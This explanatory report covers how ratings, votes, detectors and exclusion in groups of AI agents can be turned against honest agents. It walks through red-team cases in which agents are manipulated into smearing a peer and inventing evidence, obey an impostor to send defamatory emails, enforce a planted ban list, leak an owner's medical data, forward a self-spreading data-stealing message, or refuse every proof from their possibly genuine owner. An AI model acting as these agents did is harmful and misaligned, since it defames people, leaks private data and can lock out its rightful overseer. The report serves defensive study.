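# How sanctions and exclusion get turned against honest AI agents

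## Background: how groups of AI agents remove a member, and where it can go wrong

AI agents are programs built around a language model that plan a task, act through software tools and adjust to the results. Where many of them trade or work together, the people who run the group usually want a way to remove a member that cheats or does damage, so they provide ratings, reports, votes, fines and bans. These measures can also harm an agent that did nothing wrong, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because another member arranged it.

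In a hypothetical case, a marketplace hosts 100 AI agents, and one of them, owned by a two-person firm, translates contracts. One night, three buyers report within an hour that it returned files with clauses missing, and each gives it the lowest rating. Its average rating drops below the minimum for appearing in search. The marketplace also revokes the access keys of any agent that gets three reports in one week, so the agent loses its keys at 2 a.m. The owners find out in the morning and appeal. Nine days later, a staff member reads the logs and restores the keys, but the ratings stay and the regular customers have gone elsewhere.

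The agent had translated every clause. In one version, the marketplace's file converter dropped some of them, and three buyers blamed the agent in good faith. In another, the owner of a competing agent runs all three buyer accounts and made the complaints up. In both versions, the marketplace has the same record of a complaint and a low rating from each of three accounts.

### Terms

An honest agent follows the group's rules and does its assigned work, though it may make mistakes. A harmful agent breaks the rules or damages others. It may have been designed to do so, an attacker may have compromised it, or its goals may differ from what its owner intended. A sanction is any penalty the group imposes for supposed misconduct, such as a fine, a lower rating or lost access. Exclusion is a sanction that removes an agent from the group or cuts off its access, temporarily or permanently.

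The threshold is the amount of evidence at which the group imposes a sanction. In the invented marketplace, it is three reports in a week. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false positive rate is the share of honest agents (or honest acts) that the group sanctions, and the true positive rate is the share of harmful ones that it sanctions. Suppose 95 of the marketplace's 100 agents are honest and 5 are harmful, and it excludes 4 of the harmful agents and 2 of the honest ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is about 2%, but a third of the agents it excluded were honest. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. Groups accept some wrongful sanctions for the sake of deterrence, which is the reduction in misconduct when agents expect sanctions.

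### The five stages of a sanction

Every sanction starts with an observation, which can be mistaken. The buyers in the invented case saw a bad file but could not see the converter. Chains of agents make this problem worse, because the agent that visibly does the damage may only have acted on what another agent handed it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes attacks in which outside content travels through trusted agents until it reaches one with the power to write code or send email. Each handoff looks valid by itself, and a monitor that watches only the last step will blame the last agent. When the chain runs from one firm to another, each firm logs only its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out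 that nobody can join those records without shared infrastructure. A dishonest observer can also stage an event or doctor the log.

Then somebody has to make an accusation. Even an accuser acting in good faith can name the wrong agent or misunderstand the rule. Those acting in bad faith need only the right to file a report, and they are limited mainly by what they must give up to file each one and how many accounts they can file from.

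The judge may be a fixed rule, a vote, a person or another AI model. The Agent Commerce Protocol, which the platform Virtuals Protocol uses for trade between agents, holds the payment and the finished work in escrow while an "evaluator agent" assesses whether the work meets the agreed terms, which determines who gets the money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of security in agent commerce, observes that this lets agents trade work whose quality is a matter of opinion, but also gives attackers a new target, the evaluator. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vote among ten agents on the answer to a maths problem, in which seven answer correctly and three malicious agents agree on a wrong answer. If votes are weighted by past reputation, and the three have more of it than the seven combined, the wrong answer wins. A vote on a member's guilt would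 have the same flaw if it were weighted this way.

When the group imposes a sanction, it can choose the wrong penalty for an agent it has correctly identified, or act before anyone has checked the reports. A severe, automatic penalty is also easy to exploit, because an attacker knows in advance exactly what three reports will trigger.

Appeal is the last step, and it often comes late. Reid and colleagues list named arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods among the ways to undo a bad deal between agents, but add that these work only at human speed. A reviewer can uphold a wrong decision, or reverse it after the agent's customers have already left. Guilty agents can also use appeals to stay in business, and anyone who controls the reviewers can decide the outcome.

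### Honest error and deliberate abuse

Abuse takes several forms. A false accusation is a report of misconduct that did not happen or that someone else committed. Framing is a false accusation backed by planted or manipulated evidence. Griefing means using a mechanism to make others lose, even if the griefer loses too. Antisocial punishment means punishing a member who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Mechanism capture means gaining control of those who write the rules, judge the cases or carry out the sanctions. Nearly all of these are easier with Sybil identities, which one party runs and presents as independent.

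Griefing is perhaps the least familiar, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a clear case. In its payment system, agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and each payment ties up some of that trust along a chain of agents until the buyer rates the job. A good or neutral rating frees the trust, while a bad one permanently destroys it. A malicious buyer can therefore route payments through honest agents and deliberately leave bad ratings until those agents have no trust left to support honest trade. The design does not prevent this, but it limits the trust destroyed between honest agents to (H − 1) times what the attackers have paid to honest sellers, where H is the longest chain that a payment may use. If H is 4, for example, attackers can destroy at most three dollars of that trust for each dollar they pay to honest sellers.

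A mechanism can handle honest error very well and still fail against deliberate false reports. Suppose each agent in the invented marketplace serves 20 buyers a week, and each buyer has an independent 1% chance of filing a mistaken report. An honest agent then has about a one in a thousand chance of collecting three or more mistaken reports in a week, so the three-report threshold looks safe when the designers test it. But an owner with three buyer accounts can always file three reports, against any agent and in any week they choose. Raising the threshold to five would make removal by honest mistake even rarer, but the attacker would need only two more accounts.

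The trouble is that the test measured how often independent mistakes happen to pile up on one agent, and an attacker does the piling deliberately. Mistakes also fall more or less at random across the group, while an attacker picks the victim, quite possibly the best competitor. A false positive rate measured without an adversary therefore says little about the rate with one. (Even for honest error the one-in-a-thousand figure is fragile: a broken file converter produces three mistaken reports at once, and the buyers are then no longer independent.)

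Researchers test groups of agents against attackers, but seldom when a member leaves. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Membership stays fixed in 42 of them, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. This leaves little evidence on how a group withdraws access, let alone how often it withdraws it from the wrong agent.

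### The mechanisms in use in 2026

The most familiar mechanism is the marketplace rating. Amazon's AWS Marketplace, for example, lets customers rate agent products much like anything else sold online.

Reputation registries do something similar without a marketplace owner. The best known follow *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that was first proposed in August 2025 and has been live since January 2026. It defines three registries. One gives each agent an identity, and another lets clients post a score for an agent, with optional labels and a link to further evidence. The third, for independent checks of an agent's work, had no confirmed deployment on the main networks by mid-May. A buyer's software excludes agents by ignoring all those below some score, and nobody in the system judges a case or expels anyone.

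Agents have little room to appeal a rating. Under Ethereum's draft specification *ERC 8004*, the client who posted a rating can revoke it, and anyone can attach a response, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund, but no third party can remove a false rating. *ERC 8004* also requires clients to get an agent's authorisation before rating it, but states that this only partly mitigates spam, since Sybil attacks remain possible.

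Sybil attacks on agents' reputations appear to be happening already. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registry's records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 pieces of feedback. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as Sybils acting in coordination. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because it rests on reviewers' wallets having received their first money from the same source. Their cost estimate is harder to dispute. They put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents. Registrations had passed 550,000 by October, according to the AgentValve paper, but that number overstates how much trade is at stake. In the May data, only 3% to 15% of identities, depending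 on the chain, had a valid registration file and at least one service that a client could contact.

If a platform has an operator, the operator can simply ban an agent. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retail marketplace that monitors its sellers' agents for matching price rises and automatically suspends those that appear to collude from trading. In open settings, where agents meet over public infrastructure, no one has the authority to do this.

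Researchers have also proposed mechanisms that work inside a team of agents. Guard models inspect messages and block dangerous ones. SAIGuard, for example, predicts how a message would change the state of the system and can stop it before delivery. Other systems, including G-Safeguard and SentinelNet, look for harmful members using the pattern of who talks to whom, the content of messages, or an agent's history with its peers, so that the group can cut suspects off. Several rely on anomaly scores, which can also flag an honest agent with an unusual job. MiniRep, a milder system, gives less weight to a recently suspicious agent's answers and lets the agent recover its standing after a cooling-off period. But it judges quality partly by agreement with the other agents, so an agent can lose standing for being right when most of its peers are wrong.

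### How AI agents differ from human members

Much of what human organisations know about discipline also applies to groups of AI agents. For example, Reid and colleagues mention audit trails and the separation of duties, which means that no single actor can both start and approve a serious action. But four differences between human organisations and groups of agents matter for sanctions.

One person can easily create many agent identities. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, traced its more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found a single transaction that registered 182 agents. An owner whose agent has a bad record can abandon it and register another, a practice known as whitewashing. Exclusion therefore hurts an honest agent that loses two years of good ratings more than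 a harmful agent with a throwaway identity, which has almost nothing to lose.

Agents also act so fast that a failure can spread through a group before any person has time to step in, which pushes designers towards automatic sanctions. Appeals still have to wait for a person to review them. In the invented case, the translation firm lost its access in an hour and took nine days to get it back, and a real firm could face a similar delay.

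Many agents are copies or run on the same underlying model, so ten agents that report the same misconduct may all be making the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than matching reports from ten people who judged independently. MiniRep caps the combined influence of such a "clone group" for this reason, though the cap works only if the system can identify which agents share a model. An accused agent may also have copies. If a guard model misclassifies one agent's harmless habit as an attack, it will probably do the same to every copy with that habit.

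Finally, when an agent is excluded, the person or firm behind it bears the loss. Dismissal does not deter a program as it deters an employee, and Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who is accountable for what it does. Sanctions then have to deter mainly that party, who can reconfigure the agent, withdraw it or stop paying for it. The same party loses income when its agent is wrongly excluded, and a rival firm may have good commercial reasons to cause such an exclusion.

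Proposals for designing sanctions fall into four broad groups. The first would exclude suspected agents early to stop damage before it spreads, and accept that some exclusions will be wrongful. The second would exclude agents only on evidence that cannot be forged. The third would let members accuse freely but penalize them for false reports. The fourth would give the decision to a single authority, at the risk that someone takes control of that authority. The choice among them depends on five questions: whether wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence, whether judges can tell a framed agent from a guilty one, whether AI agents punish agents that did nothing wrong, what honest agents do when sanctions are often wrong, and whether anyone can undo a wrongful exclusion.

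## How false accusations and planted evidence remove honest agents

An attacker can try to get an honest agent removed by reporting it for things it did not do, planting evidence against it, or triggering an automatic detector to flag it. False reports require accounts to file them from. Planting evidence requires access to a record that the judge trusts, or a way to involve the victim in something that looks bad. Triggering a detector mainly requires knowing what it reacts to. In each case, the group removes the agent under its own rules, so the attacker does not need the power to exclude members.

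### False reports and ratings

Security researchers studied false reports long before AI agents could trade, mostly in file-sharing networks and online shops. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, sort the attacks by what they do to a reputation. Slandering means posting false negative feedback about someone else. Self-promotion means inflating one's own record, for instance through a ring of accounts that trade with one another and leave good reviews after each sale. Whitewashing gets rid of a bad record, and orchestrated attacks combine several of these methods, with different accounts playing different parts. (They also list attacks that simply knock the reputation system out of action.)

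Slander is the attack that harms an honest agent directly, but the other attacks make it stronger. Many systems give more weight to the opinions of members with good reputations, so accounts that have promoted one another can do more damage when they slander someone. This weighting also gives cheats a reason to slander whoever reports them, because a critic with a lower reputation counts for less. Hoffman and colleagues point out that colluders can slander each other's critics without ever dealing with each other, so nothing in the records connects them.

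A few accounts can change an average rating a lot. Suppose the translation agent in the invented marketplace has 20 earlier ratings that average 4.8 out of 5, and agents need at least 4.5 to appear in search. The table shows how one-star ratings from Sybil accounts change its average and that of an agent with ten times as many earlier ratings.

| False one-star ratings | Average with 20 earlier ratings | Average with 200 earlier ratings |
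|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 4.45 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 4.74 |
| 18 | 3.00 | 4.49 |

Two false one-star ratings are enough to remove the newer agent from search, while removing the established one takes 18. In general, the attacker needs more than n(a − t)/(t − 1) one-star ratings, where n is the number of earlier ratings, a is their average and t is the minimum average an agent needs to appear in search. With the values of a and t used here, this is about 9% of n.

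False ratings lower an agent's average much more easily than they raise it. A five-star rating is only half a star above the 4.5 minimum, while a one-star rating is three and a half below it. A rival with 20 ratings averaging 4.3 would therefore need eight false five-star ratings to reach the minimum. Recovery is slow for the same reason. After three false ratings, the translation agent needs nine perfect ones to get back to 4.5, and it has to earn them while buyers cannot find it in search.

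The marketplace could use a less sensitive score, such as the median. Three one-star ratings would then leave the translation agent's score at five. But an agent that cheated four buyers in ten could also keep a median of five. Hoffman and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off in which a score that reacts more slowly to negative feedback protects members better from slander but lets bad behaviour go on for longer. They add that if a group of colluders behaves well in every other respect, its slander of one member can be hard to tell from deserved criticism.

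Old ratings pose a similar problem. If they count forever, an agent can build up a good record and then cheat for some time before its score drops much, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving limited weight to history. But a long history also protected the established agent in the table. Suppose the marketplace counts only an agent's latest ten ratings, and these average 4.8. One false one-star rating that replaces a five-star one would lower the average to 4.4, even if the agent had hundreds of earlier good ratings.

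Other defences make slander more expensive or limit its effect. A marketplace can accept ratings only from accounts that have bought something. If the cheapest translation costs $5, the three false ratings would cost $15. That is more than Xiong and colleagues' estimate of a few cents at most to destroy a typical reputation on Ethereum, but still very little for a competitor. Buyers could instead rely only on their own experience, which makes other people's slander harmless but fails where most buyers and sellers have never met. Recording only positive feedback also rules out slander, but then honest members can't warn others about a fraud.

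Ratings can separate honest from dishonest agents well when nobody uses them to slander. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which 12 AI sellers offered used cars to 12 AI buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator ran up to nine of the sellers. When fewer than 30% of an identity's recent votes were positive, the operator replaced it with a new one whose rating started at 80%. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings, while those of the fraudulent identities fell to between 40% and 50%. But only buyers could vote, and the operator ran only sellers. If it had also run a few buyers, it could have voted down the honest sellers, and the gap might well have been smaller.

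### A smear on a live platform

Where agents can talk to one another, an accuser may not need a separate account for every complaint, because bystanders can repeat the accusation and add to it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test of this on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human and ran on one of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a public forum, sent each other private messages, paid each other and traded goods, and they had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

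They also voted on each other's posts and comments, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. A downvote was therefore a small sanction that any agent could impose on any other without giving a reason.

The attacker, whom Microsoft Research calls Alice, manipulated an agent called Bob into falsely and publicly accusing a third agent, Charlie, of suspicious behaviour. Alice also got a few more agents to vote for the post and add made-up support, but never posted in public. More agents joined in, and the thread reached 299 comments from 42 agents and received many upvotes. Bob wrote 108 of the comments. Some agents invented evidence, such as the claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

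Bob's original claim that Charlie was behaving suspiciously was too vague for anyone to check. If Bob had said that Charlie stole a particular file at a particular time, somebody could have checked the logs, but no log entry can prove that an agent was not behaving suspiciously. Other agents made the specific allegations later, so a reader who arrived late would have seen what looked like several witnesses.

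The votes on the objector are perhaps more worrying than the number of comments. On a platform where low scores restrict an agent's tools, defending an accused member risks a milder version of the same penalty. If agents or their owners learn from this, fewer agents will object next time, and the next thread will look even more unanimous.

Alice risked nothing, because nothing in the activity led back to the attacker. If the platform had investigated and punished the accuser, it would have punished Bob and Bob's owner, who had neither written nor approved the post. The platform already had a 30-minute delay between posts and limits on tool use, but one agent still commented 108 times in a thread about another.

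This was one successful smear, and Microsoft Research does not report how many smears failed, so the usual success rate is unknown. It also does not separate the comments that Alice prompted from those that agents made on their own. If Alice prompted most of the early invented support, the other agents were misled by what looked like evidence, but if they invented it unprompted, one planted sentence might be enough to start a pile-on. Nor does Microsoft Research say whether Charlie's score fell far enough for it to lose any tools. The test shows that agents will pile on to a false accusation and that the platform attached a penalty to low votes, but not that the pile-on led to the penalty.

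Some agents on the platform became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's private data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. New agents picked up the norm before facing any of the attacks.

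Microsoft Research reports this defence against attempts to extract private data, though, and not against smears. It is not obvious that it would carry over. An agent that has learned to share less can refuse a stranger's request by itself, but to resist a smear it has to doubt a claim that dozens of its peers have endorsed. General suspicion could even make things worse. The cautious agent warned of "an increasing amount of suspicious content on the platform lately", which is about as vague as the accusation against Charlie, and a community that is used to such warnings may be readier to believe the next one. (Among its recommendations, Microsoft Research advises that agents should not believe a claim simply because several peers repeat it. In another of its tests, the "independent" peers all belonged to the attacker.)

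In a more controlled experiment, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, gave teams of five AI agents school maths, general knowledge and programming tasks. Two of the five were attackers, and in one version of the attack they spent up to three rounds of discussion casting doubt on one honest teammate, whether or not it was right. The teams were misled into a wrong answer in 43% to 51% of cases on average, depending on the model. When the attackers did not coordinate, the figure was 27% to 47%.

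Coordination did not always help the attackers. With one model, Qwen3-235B, attackers who ganged up on a colleague succeeded in 47.8% of cases, compared with 47.4% for attackers who separately injected misinformation. The experiment measured wrong answers rather than exclusion, because the teams could not remove a member. But a team that stops listening to an honest agent loses most of the benefit of having it, without a formal decision that the agent's owner could appeal.

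### Accusations and warnings that travel between agents

Agents also pass on accusations outside any rating system. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to servers on the chat service Discord. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, run after those two weeks, in which one of these agents spread a defamatory claim on request.

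A researcher posed as Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash, by taking his display name and opening a new private channel. Ash had earlier detected the same trick in a shared channel, where it could see that the user ID had not changed, but it could not access that conversation from the new channel. The false Chris said there was an emergency because a named man was trying to harm him and others. He told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash sent the emails, and within minutes several recipients were asking the researchers about them. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook, and failed only because of an unrelated temporary suspension.

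The accused in this case was a person, not an agent, and he lost no access. The case is still relevant to agents because the accuser had to provide so little. Ash asked for no evidence, and the people who received its message could see only that it came from an agent they knew.

The researchers got the idea from an earlier attack that had partly failed. One of them had separately asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved it. Their owner then reminded both to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a channel they shared. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us", starting with friendly conversation about research and then asking for directory listings and file moves. Mira explained why it had trusted her, accepted the warning and said it would refuse such requests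 from her in future.

Doug's warning was also an accusation that spread from one agent to another without a human checking it. But Doug had received the request directly and listed the steps, which Mira could compare with its own experience. Ash had only the word of someone who claimed to be its owner. A group that wants useful warnings without smears could perhaps ask every accuser to describe what it saw first-hand, in enough detail for another agent to recognise it.

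The contrast supports only limited conclusions. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, so the difference may lie in the models. The situations also differed, since Doug was judging an outsider's request and Ash believed it was obeying its owner. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such attacks can succeed, not to estimate how often they do. Their set-up also ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should have no direct access to an agent's chat channels.

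Doug and Mira's shared caution had a drawback in another test. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They refused to believe it, congratulated each other on spotting the trick, and asked whoever was using the owner's Discord account to confirm that he was the owner, which an impostor would also have done. They were right that the email was false, but they also rejected every other form of proof that the sender offered. If an attacker really had stolen the accounts, the owner would have had no way to regain access, and the attacker could have relied on the agents to keep the owner out.

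### Planted evidence

A careful judge will want evidence beyond the accuser's word. An attacker can create that evidence by changing a record, or by arranging events so that an accurate record points to the wrong agent, for instance by disguising its own bad code as a rival's. Sometimes the accused agent provides the evidence itself by accepting blame for something it did not do.

Ash was also the target of the simplest kind of planting. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document on the website that hosted it. The researcher later added a table of "banned members", with reasons such as violence or violations of privacy, and asked Ash to enforce the bans. Ash removed the listed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

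The table presented these people's guilt as already decided, and Ash accepted it as a valid part of the rules, so nobody had to persuade it. If the researcher had accused each person in a chat message, Ash might have asked what had happened. A group of agents with a shared blocklist runs the same risk if members can edit the list, or if an agent trusts whatever it finds at a saved address. The risk can also spread between agents. Ash shared its constitution with another agent without being asked, and if that agent had adopted the document, it would have been open to the same false entries.

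As with the defamatory email, the victims were people, and the case shows that the attack is possible but not how common it is. Shapira and colleagues describe no case in which planted evidence got an honest agent excluded, but the same mechanism would work if the list named an agent.

An accurate log can also mislead. In another test on its platform, Microsoft Research had an attacker send one message telling an agent that it was an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and should report back on that agent's setup. The first agent wrote a friendly request in its own words and expanded it into a questionnaire. Over five messages, it collected the medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation of the second agent's owner, and passed them to the attacker.

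Anyone who later read the victim's messages would find a genuine request for private medical information, written in the intermediary's own words. The attacker would show up only in the intermediary's incoming messages, which may be in another firm's logs. This attacker wanted data, but someone who wanted to get rid of the intermediary could use the same method and then file a complaint with the genuine request as evidence.

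It is debatable whether the intermediary counts as honest. It collected private data for a stranger, so a group might be right to restrict it until its owner fixes the problem. Permanent exclusion would be harder to justify and would leave the attacker free to recruit another intermediary.

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with messages that spread by themselves. In a test with six agents, an attacker sent a single message that told its recipient to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents complied, and the message kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. A rule that excludes every agent seen forwarding an attack would have removed all six.

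### Provoked detectors

Automatic detectors react to fixed signs, so an attacker who learns those signs can produce them around someone else. Human malice can therefore still influence the decision, even though the detector itself has no personal motive.

The best-documented recent case comes from the online game Call of Duty, whose publisher, Activision, uses an automated anti-cheat system called Ricochet. In October 2024, Activision announced that it had disabled a "workaround" that had affected legitimate players. According to a hacker called Vizor, whose account appears in PC Gamer's *'I had my fun' says hacker*, Ricochet searched players' machines for pieces of text that it associated with cheating software, and it permanently banned players who had received such text in a private message.

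Vizor tried this on their own account first and was promptly banned. They then wrote a script that joined one game after another and sent a message in each, so that the bans continued while Vizor was on holiday. As Activision added new text to Ricochet's list, Vizor used that too. The bans ended after a second hacker made the method widely known.

The number of victims is disputed. Vizor claimed "thousands upon thousands", while Activision said the number was small. Both had a reason to give the figure they did, and neither press account includes an independent count. Activision also said it had restored every affected account, in a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *Threat actor says 'thousands' of Call of Duty players banned* (2024), but PC Gamer found players replying to the announcement who said they were still locked out.

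Vizor said they could have gone on unnoticed for years as long as they chose random players and "no one famous". Consistent with this, Gwilliam reports in *CoD ban exploit might actually be much worse than Activision says* that one of the players banned that October was a content creator, who had an audience to complain to. An unknown player who protests a ban sounds much like a real cheat doing the same, and a small firm whose agent loses its access would have the same problem.

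Two design choices made the attack possible. Ricochet treated text on a player's machine as the player's own, although anyone in the game could put text there. It also imposed the heaviest penalty on the basis of a single sign, without a second check of a different kind. Ricochet may well have made few mistakes in ordinary play, where honest players seldom have such text on their machines, but Vizor could put it there whenever they liked. Vizor had nothing to gain except amusement, so a defence that assumed a profit motive would not have stopped them.

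Vizor exploited signs that Ricochet already used, but an attacker can also influence which signs a detector learns. In the 2000s, security researchers built systems that studied suspicious network traffic and automatically wrote "signatures", patterns that a filter could use to block new computer worms. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker can feed such a system traffic that leads it to write a signature matching legitimate traffic. The filter then blocks that traffic, much as an allergic immune system reacts to something harmless.

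An allergy attack can do more damage than the trick with Ricochet because the attacker does not have to reach each victim. Once the system adopts a bad signature, it blocks all matching traffic, including traffic from people the attacker has never heard of. Groups of AI agents would be especially exposed if their detectors learned this way. If an attacker's harmful messages imitated one popular agent's standard phrases, the detector might learn to treat those phrases as a warning sign and flag every copy of that agent.

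The guard models that screen messages between agents could be open to both kinds of attack. A guard reads text, and much of the text that an agent in a group holds came from someone else. Honest agents may collect dangerous text by doing their job well. During the Agents of Chaos tests, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast an announcement containing hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised them as an attempt to steal data and refused to send them. A crude detector that searched agents' records for attack text would have found it in the records of the agent that stopped the attack.

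A guard that understands context should avoid that mistake, because it can tell an agent that quotes an attack from one that carries it out. It would still have trouble with an honest agent that an attacker had tricked into doing something suspicious, as with the onboarding buddy, because the suspicious behaviour would be real.

Tao and colleagues' system runs two checks before it cuts off an agent. It first looks for suspicious patterns in which agents support or question which others. For example, if trust in one agent drops suddenly after only a few others criticize it, the system flags the critics. But two honest agents that had caught a third one cheating would produce much the same pattern. The system therefore gives flagged agents trap questions, chosen because malicious agents tend to answer them differently from honest ones, and cuts off only those whose answers confirm that they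 are malicious.

That is better than banning an agent for a single suspicious sign, because an attacker who makes an honest agent look suspicious does not control how it answers. But the system detected colluding attackers with at most 88% accuracy, in tests where the attackers were trying to mislead the team, not to get an honest member cut off. The penalty is also permanent. The system removes all outgoing links from an agent it confirms as an attacker, so an honest agent that failed the trap questions could no longer tell the others it had been misjudged.

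## The case for excluding suspected agents early

The argument for excluding suspected agents early is mainly that waiting for proof may allow more harm than a wrongful exclusion would cause. A harmful agent can do its damage within minutes, and other agents may spread it, as in Microsoft Research's test where one message led six agents in turn to give up private data. Proof takes much longer, especially when several firms hold parts of the log. Meanwhile, a wrongful exclusion may do the group little harm. If the invented marketplace wrongly removes its translation agent, buyers can switch to another almost at once, perhaps one that runs on the same model, and the owner can restart the old agent later with its memory intact.

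### A rule for a single decision

Suppose a group suspects an agent and has to decide now. If it keeps a harmful agent, it loses h. If it excludes an honest one, it loses v, the value of that agent's work. Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful. Keeping the agent then costs ph on average, and excluding it costs (1 − p)v. Exclusion is cheaper when

ph > (1 − p)v, or equivalently p > v/(v + h).

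Suppose v is 1 and h is 50. The group should then exclude any agent whose probability of being harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. At that threshold, 51 exclusions would on average remove 50 honest agents and one harmful one, and the group would break even.

Only harm that exclusion can still prevent counts toward h. If an agent has already leaked a customer list, excluding the agent will not undo the leak. So h is often largest before anything has gone wrong, when there is also the least evidence against the agent.

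If a substitute takes over so quickly that v is only 0.1, the threshold falls further, to 0.2%. But v depends on whose losses count. The marketplace loses a few days of one agent's work, while the translation firm may lose its customers for good. If counting the firm's losses raises v to 10, the threshold is about 17%.

The rule can also lead to excluding every agent before anyone has made an accusation. In the invented marketplace, 5 of the 100 agents are harmful, so an agent about which nothing else is known has a 5% chance of being harmful. With v at 1 and h at 50, that is above the threshold. Keeping everyone would gain the marketplace 95 from the honest agents and lose it 250 to the harmful ones, so it would do better to close. To stay open, it has to vet agents before admitting them or limit the damage any one of them can do.

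### How much damage one agent can do

The size of h varies a lot with the task. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and made one of them argue for wrong answers. The agents answered each question over ten rounds, reading their neighbours' answers and reasoning between rounds. On 153 factual statements to be judged true or false, the five honest agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 67% in a star-shaped network, but only from 93% to 84% in a chain.

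The attacker did much less damage when the agents could work out the answer for themselves. On school maths problems, accuracy in the star-shaped network fell by only about two percentage points. When the attacker defended prejudiced statements, the honest agents still recognised nearly all of them as biased. But adding honest agents did not reliably reduce the damage from false facts. In the star-shaped network, accuracy ended at 75% with seven honest agents and 71% with nine.

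An attacker can also do damage without saying anything obviously false. Xie, Zhu and colleagues placed one such agent in otherwise cooperative teams (*Who's the Mole?*, 2025). In teams of equals that wrote short programs, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% when the hidden attacker kept steering the discussion towards a slightly different problem. The damage grew as the discussion went from one round to four.

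Perhaps the clearest evidence for acting early comes from *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026), which simulated a social network where fraudulent agents tried to talk honest ones into sending them money. Fraudsters running on the model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 11% of private conversations limited to five rounds and 60% of those limited to 40. Removing such a fraudster after five rounds would prevent most of the fraud, but a group that waited for a victim to complain would act too late to protect that victim.

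### What cutting off suspects restores

Ren and colleagues tested exclusion too, in a network with 100 honest agents and 10 fraudulent ones. An AI monitor read the agents' public posts and comments, gave each agent a risk score between 0 and 1, and removed those above a fixed threshold. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-V3, the share of honest agents that lost money fell from 15% to 3%. Warning labels on fraudulent posts and in private chats, which left the fraudsters in the network, reduced it only to 10%.

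The monitor caught about three-quarters of these fraudsters and removed no honest agents, though the fraudsters were trying to get money, not to frame anyone. Warnings also worked as an alternative to exclusion. When all the honest agents warned one another about attempted fraud, only 2% lost money.

In a small team, an attacker's wrong statements can still influence the outcome after the attacker is excluded, because honest members may already have accepted them. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to teams of five agents, two of which worked together to promote a wrong answer. The teams discussed each question for three rounds and then voted.

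The defences they tested included G-Safeguard, which isolates suspects during the discussion, and their own system, STAR. STAR checks each message sentence by sentence, corrects false statements from suspects, and leaves suspects out of the final vote. They also tested STAR with either the corrections or the exclusion from voting switched off. The table shows the percentage of questions that teams running on GPT-5-Nano, a lightweight version of GPT-5, answered correctly.

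| Defence | General knowledge | Common sense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| STAR, exclusion from the vote only | 52.8 | 16.5 | 20.3 |
| STAR, corrections only | 73.8 | 50.3 | 33.3 |
| STAR, both | 80.0 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| G-Safeguard, isolation during discussion | 70.3 | 45.3 | 52.0 |

Leaving suspects out of the vote helped only a little, probably because they had already misled the others. Isolating them during the discussion helped far more. This supports acting early, although the two methods compared, G-Safeguard and STAR, also differ in how they pick suspects. But on two of the three question sets, correcting the suspects' messages and letting them vote worked slightly better than isolating them.

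A correction harms an honest agent much less than exclusion does, because an agent that the checker wrongly suspects can still take part. But corrections work only against false statements, and only when the checker is better informed than the agent. They cannot undo a payment that an agent has already sent or the theft of a password.

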